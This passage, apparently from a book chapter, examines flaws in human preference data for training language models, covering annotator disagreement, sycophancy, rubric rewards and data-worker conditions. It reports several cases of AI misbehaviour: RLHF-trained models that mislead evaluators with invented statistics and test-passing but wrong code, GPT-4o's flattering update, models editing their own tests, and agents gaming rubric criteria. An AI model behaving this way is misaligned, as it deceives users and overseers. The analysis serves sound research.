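A dataset that records only the chosen and rejected responses looks the same in all four cases, so developers need other evidence to identify the problem.

### Responses that are nearly equal

Close comparisons became more common as Llama 2 improved. Over 14 weekly batches, the share of comparisons in which annotators rated one response "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attributed this to the chat model increasingly giving annotators two equally good responses.

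The team asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to more complex ones. Reward scores for the model's responses fell from batch to batch, which suggests that the prompts became harder, yet the responses still became more alike in quality.

The batches also grew, from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. The last four batches contain 55% of all comparisons, so Meta collected most of its data when annotators found it hardest to choose.

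The gap narrows for the same reason that a model learns little from very easy prompts. If 40% of responses contain a serious fault, 48% of pairs have exactly one faulty response. If only 5% of responses do, that share falls below 10%.

Collecting more votes on close pairs is expensive, and the benefit is small because the responses hardly differ. If annotators pick the slightly better response 55% of the time, a developer needs about 160 independent votes for the majority to be right 90% of the time. Discarding close pairs, as the Llama 3 team did, avoids this expense, and annotators' time would be better spent on prompts where the model still fails.

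People may not hold firm preferences between such responses. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online participants compared AI responses and explained each choice. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected, presented as the one they had selected. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

One participant had chosen a response linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. After the swap, they praised the other response for its "specific and accurate information", although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

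This does not mean that 91% of the original choices were arbitrary. The participants could no longer see both responses and had no reason to distrust the page, and 40% of them showed some awareness of the swaps. But the result weakens one of the checks described earlier, in which reviewers read annotators' reasons to find misreadings. Wu found that explanations of unnoticed swaps were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write.

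The participants also agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF only 56.1% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, that is a kappa of about 0.12.

In a separate experiment, Wu trained two small reward models after reversing 30% of the labels. Reversing the closest pairs almost eliminated the gap between chosen and rejected scores, while reversing the clearest pairs left most of it intact. Every label in the targeted group was wrong, so the test resembles a consistent bias on close pairs more than it resembles guessing. The result still suggests that developers who keep close pairs should check them most carefully.

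### Annotators who want different things

Annotators can disagree strongly even when nobody is mistaken. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets that keep each annotator's judgement. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each labelled by four people. The HelpSteer2 data used in the study has about 12,000 pairs, each labelled by three to five people, including pairs that Nvidia had left out because annotators disagreed widely.

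They counted preferences as diverging when annotators chose different responses, unless everyone had expressed at most a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements by cause:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
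| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model is capable of the task | 4% | 4% |
| Answering versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one disagreement can have several causes. In one example, the request is to pretend to be a database server. One response describes itself as a robust server, and the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Both are sensible readings of the request.

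Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect personal preferences rather than annotator error. The evidence supports this, with some uncertainty. They developed the categories from only 100 disagreements per dataset, and when three of them labelled the same pairs, their agreement had a kappa of just under 0.6. A person who attributes a disagreement to length may also overlook a factual error that one of the annotators noticed.

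A single label hides disagreement among annotators. Suppose three of five annotators prefer a one-sentence answer about the sea and two prefer a page-long one. The majority label is the same as if all five had preferred the short answer. A reward model trained on all five labels should learn a score gap of 0.41 between the two answers, which corresponds to a 60% preference for the short one. A model trained only on majority labels learns to treat the short answer as simply better, and its loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

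Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that were about as decisive on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs where they agreed, whether the training used majority labels or every individual label. On MultiPref, a model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average win probability of 79% on pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and 66% on pairs that most annotators called a tie. Training on every individual label reduced these to 67% and 58%.

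Reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response can represent a split in opinion. They were better at distinguishing pairs on which opinion was divided from pairs on which it was not, improving AUROC by 0.16. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one group above a random example of the other, and guessing gives 0.5.

Filtering for agreement, as Nvidia did, removes many of the pairs where people want different things. The remaining labels are more consistent, but the model has less evidence about when users differ. For refusals, a developer can write a policy and treat labels that contradict it as errors, but no policy on length will suit everyone. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, one default personality "can't capture every preference".

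### Answers that annotators cannot check

Training on human judgements rewards answers that people believe are correct. If people cannot tell which answers are correct, a model can earn a higher reward by becoming more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers.

In the first task, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chooses between two answers to a question and argues for its choice. In the second, it writes a program to solve a difficult problem. The researchers used PPO to train SFT models with about 7 billion parameters.

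The reading task used two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, evaluators had been observed writing only 2.4 simple tests on average, so the reward was a pass on the two easiest tests for each problem. This matched human judgement better than a full set of tests did.

Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten computing or electronics students had ten minutes to judge each program. For each task, they saw responses generated before and after training to 250 questions, without knowing which were which.

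| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly improved. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the wrong answers had become more persuasive. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance.

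The trained reading model invented statistics and quotations that sounded authoritative, and it stopped contradicting itself when defending a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the evaluators' tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program was clearer and passed 58.3% of the full set, but it failed the evaluator's first test.

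Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort does not explain the results. But three minutes is very little for the reading task, since a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace.

The main dispute is about how realistic the training was. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found flaws that made this outcome much more likely. During PPO, the reading model received only the first 482 tokens of each passage. According to GPT-4o, those tokens contained too little information to answer the question in 86 to 89% of cases. The reward models did not receive the passage at all, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it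 sounded. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They provided full passages, replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70% as the reward rose. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not test the new models on people.

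Wen replied that developers with limited computing power often shorten texts in this way. He also defended hiding the passage from the reward model, arguing that busy people cannot check a long passage either. This fairly describes the condition the experiment tested, but the original paper had presented its set-up as standard practice.

The experiments therefore show what can happen when the reward contains little information about correctness, but not how often that is the case in ordinary post-training. In an additional test consistent with this reading, Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, and the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. For tasks with checkable answers, an automatic test can provide that kind of reward.

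### Confident, long and flattering answers

Style can lead annotators to accept an error they could have caught. Wen and colleagues cite separate experiments from 2023 in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, were wordy or agreed with the user. They also describe a model that was trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and learned to write longer but worse responses.

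Style is a legitimate reason to choose between two correct answers. When Touvron and colleagues compared Llama 2 with ChatGPT on factual questions, annotators sometimes preferred Llama 2's response for its style when both were correct. Style becomes a problem if it also leads annotators to prefer a wrong answer. According to the study of diverging preferences, people also differ in how much detail they want, even if annotators as a group tend to favour longer responses.

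A reward model can also favour longer responses when annotators have no consistent preference for them. As Wu reversed more labels, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half reversed, though the two figures may be different kinds of correlation. Reversing half the labels leaves them with no information about quality, but the reward model still tended to score longer responses higher.

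Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views, as summarized in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) aims to trace how such a bias toward sycophancy passes from the comparisons to the reward and then to the trained model.

The exact solution to the PPO and DPO objective, which earlier showed how training can favour correct answers, can also magnify a slight bias. Suppose responses differ only in whether they agree with a mistaken user, and agreeing responses earn a reward higher by $\Delta$. Training that reached this solution would change the odds of agreement as follows:

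$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before training} \times e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

If annotators prefer the agreeing response 52.5% of the time, the reward model learns to score agreement 0.1 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of 2.7. A model that agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time would then agree with them 40% of the time. A bias this small would be hard to notice by reading the labels.

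Responses usually differ in other ways too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes an analysis of this general case, in which the direction of change depends on the covariance between agreement and reward among the starting model's responses. A small amount of training makes the model more agreeable if its agreeing responses score higher on average.

AI judges have a related weakness. Wu had fifteen of them choose between two responses, then falsely told them they had picked the other one. Nine almost always corrected the mistake. But when Wu correctly named their choice and pressed them to change it, the median judge gave in 91.4% of the time. Replacing people with these judges would not stop social pressure in a conversation from influencing the judgement.

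### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often indicates a real problem, but users can also give a thumbs-up to a response because it agrees with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

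This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no ablation isolating the effect of the rating buttons. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could sometimes make sycophancy worse. The case is therefore good evidence that a popular model can be sycophantic, but weaker evidence that user ratings caused the sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results and later called that decision wrong.

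User ratings had shaped the model's training, and user preferences then helped decide whether it was ready for release. A bias towards agreeable answers would raise scores on both, so the preference results could not expose a problem with the ratings. The testers, who judged the model differently, came closest to finding the problem. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests and allowing concerns about behaviour to block a release even when user results are good.

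A developer can apply the same idea to annotation by including gold items in which the confident or flattering response is wrong. Annotators who often misjudge these items need more training or a separate accuracy check before they state an overall preference.

### Why more votes may not help

The earlier calculation of how much a majority vote helps assumed that each annotator was right about 85% of the time. The table gives the results for lower accuracies, again with independent errors:

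| One annotator | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 95% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 65% |
| 45% | 43% | 41% | 35% |

When evaluators are right less than half the time, adding votes makes the wrong label more likely and also makes it look better supported. In the reading experiment, evaluators were right 41.5% of the time after the model was trained with the task-specific reward. If that were their accuracy on every question, a majority of three independent evaluators would be right 37% of the time.

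Average accuracy above 50% is not enough to make a majority vote reliable either. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of questions and 30% of the time on the rest, which are misleading, for an average of 70%. A majority vote of 15 independent annotators would be right on only 81% of questions, because it would be wrong on nearly all the misleading ones. If annotators were right 70% of the time on every question, the vote would be right on 95%.

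Real data show a similar shortfall. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people checked facts in 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models, with about five usable ratings per sentence. Individual ratings were 75.1% accurate. If errors had been independent, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time, but the actual majority vote was right only 80.6% of the time. Uneven numbers of ratings and the treatment of ties may account for some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from sentences that misled many people.

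Majority voting can even strengthen a preference for flattery. In the earlier example, annotators favoured agreement 52.5% of the time, and training raised the model's rate of agreement with mistaken users from 20% to 40%. If the developer replaced each label with the majority vote of five such annotators, 54.7% of the labels would favour agreement, and by the same formula the trained model would agree with mistaken users 62% of the time.

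Extra votes are still useful for finding disagreement, provided the developer keeps the individual votes and not only the winner. A three-to-two split shows that a pair is close, contested or confusing.

### Tasks where judging is easier than producing

People can sometimes still judge a model's answers when the model is better than they are at the task. For example, someone who cannot solve an equation may still be able to check a proposed solution by substituting it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports an experiment in which people answered exam questions less accurately than AI models but judged the models' answers fairly well.

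A 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model was right 46.09% of the time on mathematics questions from the GAOKAO, China's university entrance exam. People who critiqued its answers reached the correct result 53.12% of the time. People who judged critiques of the answers did so 56.25% of the time.

These percentages are consistent with a set of 128 answers. If there were 128, the first gain was nine answers and could partly be due to chance. Even the best result left more than 40% of judgements wrong. But the later steps did not take more time. On an English test with a 72-billion-parameter model, people took 22 minutes to answer the questions themselves and 15 minutes to judge critiques.

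Judging is not always this much easier. The programs in the next experiment defeated experienced programmers who had far longer than ten minutes.

### Tools and AI-written critiques

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find faults in code. To get difficult examples with known answers, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The programmers tried to choose bugs that an AI critic would miss at least once in three attempts.

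One task asks for a function that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with the folder's name. A path into another folder whose name begins the same way could pass that check, so users might open files that should be off limits. The code looks reasonable at a glance, and a simple test would probably not reveal the problem.

Programmers from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data reviewed the altered code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the programmers' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software and the difficulty of the bugs.

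CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless". Most of the tasks in that data did not involve code, although CriticGPT had trained on code. This is direct evidence that errors survive human review in a commercial training set, but the count does not give an overall error rate.

The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. When programmers started from its comments and removed or edited the bad ones, they found about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. Their reviews were also more thorough than those of unaided programmers. The experiment measured the quality of written reviews, not how much the same help would improve preference rankings or a model trained on them.

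Jain and colleagues measured accuracy more directly in their fact-checking experiment. They built an AI checker that searched the web and assessed each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid attempts that reached the most common verdict. They accepted that verdict when confidence was above 62% and used human majority votes for the other 280 sentences.

| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
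|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with people judging the uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown search results and quotations | 91.3% |

On the sentences where the AI checker was least sure, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time, so people helped most there. The final gain of 2 points implies that human accuracy on those sentences rose to about 85% once people could see the evidence. The correct answers came from high-quality human raters, which suggests that people can judge these facts well under better conditions.

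Search results and quotations let people form their own judgement, but when the researchers also displayed the AI checker's verdict and confidence, people relied too much on the checker, including when it was wrong. In Skywork's filtering experiment, described earlier, annotators' checks were also more useful when they had search engines and other tools.

As people in the fact-checking experiment gained practice, the search results and quotations stopped improving their accuracy, and displays that included the checker's own conclusions lowered it. A developer who introduces such a tool therefore has to keep comparing assisted with unassisted annotators.

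## Tests, rubrics and experts where simple rankings fail

Tools can help annotators judge difficult answers, but some tasks don't need a human judge. A computer can test code by running it, or compare the result of a calculation with the known answer. No such check exists for a legal brief or medical advice, so developers now pay specialists to write down what a good answer must contain.

### One coding problem with a verifiable reward

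Suppose a prompt asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, which is the middle value when the numbers are in order, or the average of the middle two if the list has an even number of values. The developer's two unit tests require the function to return 2 for [3, 1, 2] and 2.5 for [4, 1, 3, 2].

The model writes eight programs, and a computer runs each one on both tests in an isolated environment. A program that passes both gets a reward of 1, and any other program gets 0. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. If two programs pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing program's reward is 0.75 above it and each failing one's is 0.25 below. The update makes the passing programs more probable and the failing ones less probable, in proportion to these differences. If only one program passes, its reward is 0.875 above the average, so the update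 reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

When tests score a program, no annotator or reward model is involved, so a confident comment at the top doesn't raise the reward. The tests also stay valid as the model changes, whereas a reward model needs fresh comparisons. But the reward depends only on what the tests check. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 article in The Verge about the market for training data, points out that ugly, inefficient code can still run. A clear program and an unreadable one get the same reward if both pass.

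### Why Llama 3 405B needed execution feedback

The Llama team used test results to build SFT data. Training the 405-billion-parameter model on coding data it had generated did not improve it until the team added execution feedback, meaning the results of running the code.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this. SFT moves the parameters in the direction that makes an example more probable, which is the gradient of its log-probability. Averaged over responses that the model itself writes, these movements cancel out:

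$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = 0$$

As in Pan and colleagues' argument about DPO, the reason is that the probabilities of all responses sum to one. In a limited sample the cancellation is not exact, but the remainder is chance variation, which can make the model worse as easily as better.

Testing a model's programs by running them adds information that the samples alone lack. Suppose 60% of the programs are correct. If the developer trains only on programs that pass a perfect set of tests, all the training examples are correct. If the tests pass every correct program but also one in five wrong ones, 88% of the training examples are correct.

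To correct a failed solution, the Llama team gave the model the original problem, the faulty code and the error messages, and the model could then change either the code or the tests. Only dialogues that passed every check went into the SFT data. After each round of training, the improved model generated the data for the next round.

The same model wrote the solutions and the tests, which weakens this method. A model that misunderstands a problem can write a wrong program and a test that accepts it, and a model that is allowed to edit its tests can change them until a wrong program passes. The team acknowledged that its checks did not ensure complete correctness. It also published no comparison of scores with and without execution feedback, so the size of the gain is unknown.

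Running code is a poor way to judge explanations or documentation. For those tasks, the team had Llama 3 document existing code and then try to rebuild the code from the documentation alone. Llama 3 compared the result with the original, and the team kept the examples it rated highest. This produced about 1.2 million dialogues, out of 2.7 million synthetic coding examples in the SFT data.

### Faulty tests and wrong reference answers

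A program that computes the average instead of the median would pass both median tests above, because the average and median are both 2 for the list 3, 1, 2 and both 2.5 for the list 4, 1, 3, 2. A third test with the list 1, 2, 9 would catch this error, because the median is 2 and the average is 4.

Suppose that before training, 10% of the model's programs correctly compute the median, 30% compute the average instead but still pass the tests, and the rest fail. Training rewards the first two groups equally. If it eliminates the failures and leaves the ratio between the other two groups unchanged, the measured pass rate will rise from 40% to 100%, but 75% of the programs will incorrectly compute the average.

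This fault is like a systematic labelling error, because a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. Wen and colleagues found a similar effect when they rewarded programming models only for passing the two easiest tests.

Tests can also be too strict. If the prompt doesn't say what to do with an empty list but a hidden test requires a particular error message, most correct programs will fail. Training then pushes the model away from good solutions and towards guessing what the test's author wanted.

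In mathematics, the check usually compares the model's final answer with a recorded one, which may be wrong. A wrong recorded answer does the most harm when the model is likely to make the same mistake. Suppose the model generates eight responses to a problem. If the recorded answer contains a typing error, all eight will probably get a reward of 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. But if the recorded answer comes from a common mistake, one of the eight may repeat it. Training then reinforces that response, because its reward is 0.875 above the group's average, while the rewards for the seven correct responses are each 0.125 below.

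A model learns nothing in this kind of training from problems it always or never solves, as the earlier calculation for groups of eight answers showed. If it never solves a problem, the problem may be too hard or its recorded answer may be wrong. To find useful questions about images, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, ran four models and kept only the questions on which the models disagreed. This removes questions that every model finds easy, but models can also disagree because a question is ambiguous. Where a dataset's recorded answers seemed unreliable, the researchers withheld them from the models that wrote the grading criteria.

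### How a rubric becomes a reward

Most professional work has no equivalent of a unit test. Whether a consulting report is good depends on the client and what they need it for. Developers therefore break the judgement into smaller questions with a rubric, a written list of criteria often specific to one prompt.

*Feeding the machine* describes an example from a medical benchmark that OpenAI released. When a user asks about an unresponsive neighbour, the model earns credit for advising them to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. The benchmark contains nearly 50,000 criteria in total.

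Yu and colleagues describe the scoring in detail. Each criterion has a weight of 3 if missing it would be a definite error, 2 if it is important and 1 if it is merely helpful. An AI judge gives the response 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The researchers run the judge three times and take the median mark, which reduces random mistakes. The reward is the weighted sum

$$r = \sum_k w_k\, s_k$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_k$ is the mark.

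The table applies this to the prompt that asked for three sentences explaining to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty. Response A is correct and uses the word "evaporates". Response D has three clear sentences but claims that the sea stays salty because it never loses water. The criteria and marks are invented.

| Criterion | Type | Weight | Response A | Response D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers carry dissolved salt from rocks into the sea | Essential | 3 | 1 | 1 |
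| The salt stays behind when water evaporates | Essential | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly three sentences | Essential | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A ten-year-old would know every word | Additional | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| An everyday comparison | Additional | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 11 | 9 | 8 |

A developer could divide these totals by 11 and use the results, 0.82 and 0.73, as rewards for reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues instead build preference pairs for DPO. A chosen response needs full marks on the essential criteria, with at most one half mark. A rejected response must fail an essential criterion outright or get half marks on at least two. The two totals must also differ by a minimum amount.

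The rule about essential criteria matters because a response can fail one and still get the highest score by meeting enough minor criteria. If the rubric had two more one-point criteria that only response D met, D would lead by 10 to 9. D still could not become the chosen response, because it fails the essential criterion on evaporation.

A ranking would record only that A beat D. The rubric also records where D lost its points, so a reviewer can check that one mark without judging both responses again. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give a simple vocabulary compared with a complete explanation, and annotators disagree about such questions. In *Feeding the machine*, Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at Cohere, objects that reinforcement learning needs a single reward and works badly when several conflicting values have to coexist. A weighted sum provides a single reward, but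 it fixes in advance how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another.

### Experiments with rubrics

Yu and colleagues first tested whether rubrics make an AI judge more accurate. The judge was Qwen3-VL, a 30-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text, and it had to pick the better of two responses. The table shows its accuracy with a plain prompt, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with a rubric written for the question:

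| Test set | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench | 75.8% | 72.5% | 82.1% |
| VL-RewardBench | 65.5% | 60.2% | 73.5% |
| MLLM-as-a-Judge | 70.7% | 70.2% | 69.1% |
| VisionArena | 74.1% | 72.2% | 75.5% |
| WildVision | 72.5% | 70.8% | 73.9% |
| Average | 71.7% | 69.2% | 74.8% |

The average gain of 3.1 points comes almost entirely from the first two sets. On VisionArena and WildVision, which consist of users' votes, the rubric added only 1.4 points. Those tests used 1,200 pairs each, so gains of that size could be due to chance. A rubric may help a judge find errors but do little to help it predict which of two acceptable answers a user would prefer.

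The researchers then trained the same model on preference pairs selected in two ways. Outcome-based filtering sorts the model's responses by whether the final answer is correct, and rubric-based filtering uses the rules described above.

| Training data | AI2D (diagrams) | ChartQA (charts) | M3CoT (multi-step reasoning) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 84.10 | 82.32 | 77.00 | 81.14 |
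| Outcome-based pairs | 78.53 | 75.48 | 73.45 | 75.82 |
| Rubric-based pairs | 85.95 | 83.02 | 79.11 | 82.69 |

Rubrics beat outcome labels by 6.9 points but improved on the original model by only 1.6. Most of the margin exists because outcome labels made the model worse, possibly because they can make a response "chosen" even if it reached the right answer through bad reasoning. A larger test on the team's own benchmark showed a similar pattern. The original model scored 59.48, the rubric-trained model 61.01 and a baseline that constrained the style of responses 52.36.

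Neither experiment compared rubrics with human rankings. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) comes closer, in a study of agents that search the web and write long reports. The researchers trained a model to write a rubric for each query and tested how often the resulting scores matched human preferences. They compared these rubrics with a general rubric that people had written for all queries and with judges that scored or compared reports directly. The query-specific rubrics did better than the general one. AI judges also scored the trained agents' reports, so a preference that these judges share could inflate the benefit.

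### How a model can exploit the criteria

A rubric rewards only what its author thought of. Suppose a response meets all five criteria for the salt prompt but adds, within its three sentences, that fish make some of the salt. It scores 11 out of 11, because no criterion penalizes false statements. In the scheme used by Yu and colleagues, every weight is positive, so an extra claim can raise the total but never lower it. If a prompt doesn't limit length, the easiest way to score highly is to mention everything a criterion might cover.

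The rubrics missed some faults, so the researchers had to add rules to discard responses that repeated themselves in loops or mixed languages, whatever their score. They also cite several earlier methods that revise rubrics during training so that a model can't keep exploiting a fixed list.

Agents can also exploit a check by reaching the measured result through the wrong steps. If the only criterion is that an email was sent, an agent can earn full credit for sending it to the wrong person. Aakash Sabharwal, a vice-president at the data company Scale AI, told The Verge that it is important to check more than one action. Each additional check takes work to write and can contain mistakes.

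The judge is another source of error. If it reads the criteria too literally, a model trained against it may learn to satisfy that literal reading.

### What specialists do

Developers used to pay annotators mainly to write answers and rank responses. They now also pay specialists to find problems a model gets wrong, correct its reasoning, write rubrics and grade responses against them. According to Fortune (2026), contractors for Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, grade models on small tasks such as drafting a financial memo or legal brief.

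In the essay *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes how a friend corrected a model's reasoning to produce mathematical data for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. The friend wrote a question with a single final answer and gave both to the model, which tried to construct the reasoning that led to the answer. If the reasoning was wrong, he marked the first faulty line and wrote the correct step, and the model continued from there. It usually took up to three or four corrections to reach a sound solution. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve each question and answer.

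Marking the first wrong step in a solution gives the developer more information than rejecting the whole solution. In DPO, rejecting the whole solution would also penalize the correct lines before the mistake. If the first mistake is at line 12 and someone corrects it, the developer learns that lines 1 to 11 are sound and gets a better line 12.

Rubrics take much longer to produce than rankings. Rubric writers told The Verge that a single rubric may contain over a dozen criteria and can take ten hours or more to refine. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, said that to plan rubrics for consulting, the company would list the industries consultants work in, then the kinds of consulting in each, and then the reports each kind requires.

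People in the data industry said that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. If each rubric took ten hours at $50 an hour, it would cost $500, and 100,000 of them would cost $50 million. At the price of the AI judgements in Tülu 3, $500 would buy about 12,500 preference pairs.

### Pay and scale

Advertised pay for some professions is far above the rate of about $30 that *Feeding the machine* gives for Surge AI, a large supplier of rankings and other training data. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) found recruiters offering $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, and *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports rates of $100 or more for specialized professionals.

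Most figures on the size of the market come from the companies or from people who invest in them. Mercor told Fortune that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. Investors and industry insiders estimated for The Verge that AI developers spent over $10 billion on training data that year, and that about five companies accounted for most of it. bianet, a Turkish news site, puts Mercor's gross annualized revenue at roughly $2 billion in June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that the annualized AI-training revenue of Handshake, a rival, rose from $550 million to nearly $1 billion.

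The companies also make claims about quality that are hard to verify. Mercor says it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants, and Surge advertises Fields Medal winners among its experts. These claims are about hiring and don't show how carefully the experts work or how many of their rubrics contain errors. Surge's and Mercor's criticisms of each other are no more reliable, since the two companies compete for the same few customers.

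### What workers report

Workers describe conditions that differ from those advertised. The friend in circe's essay joined at an advertised $50 an hour. About half of his tasks involved reviewing other people's questions, which paid $25. If the model quickly solved a question he wrote, the platform counted it as too easy and paid nothing.

bianet interviewed a communications specialist who worked on a project for a leading AI developer. She said that the client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task and that the platform withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The number of workers tripled, and she went from billing 20 hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks. Team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changing guidelines, and workers worried that one poor rating could cost them the job. Another worker lost his place on a 30-person team at the Russian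 company Yandex when a two-year project ended without notice.

A retail specialist's job at Mercor was to write tasks that the model would fail. Her target time per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the software that monitored her computer and used chatbots to help write the prompts, although the platforms forbid this.

Some of these disputes have reached the courts. In April 2026, according to bianet, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that, among other things, it misclassified contractors and didn't pay them for waiting time. The same month, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits after a data breach, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs said that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. Meta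 paused its work with the company while it investigated the breach.

These accounts come from workers willing to talk to reporters and may not be typical. bianet notes that some contractors do well in this work and value the flexible hours and high pay.

### How working conditions could affect the data

The rules for pay and time create incentives that could damage the data, although none of this reporting measures its quality. If mathematicians earn nothing when the model succeeds, they can profit from a wrong reference answer or an ambiguous question, because either can make a correct solution look like a failure. Reviewers are supposed to catch both, but on Outlier they earned half as much per hour as the people who wrote the questions.

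Strict time limits probably do the most harm on difficult tasks. The CriticGPT researchers attributed the bugs that programmers missed mainly to short reviews. A specialist who loses pay for exceeding the limit has a reason to stop checking as it approaches, or to choose simpler problems.

If the guidelines change halfway through a project, two rubrics for similar prompts may weight the same fault differently, and the model receives inconsistent rewards. Dismissing a team after two years also loses the experience that made its judgements consistent.

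Specialists who secretly use chatbots defeat the purpose of hiring them. A developer pays for a lawyer's knowledge of what makes a brief good, but may receive criteria that a language model wrote and that share the model's blind spots. Selecting people by qualifications can't prevent this. A developer could have a second specialist solve a random sample of the problems without seeing the reference answers, and pay the full rate for that work.

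### The remaining role of human rankings

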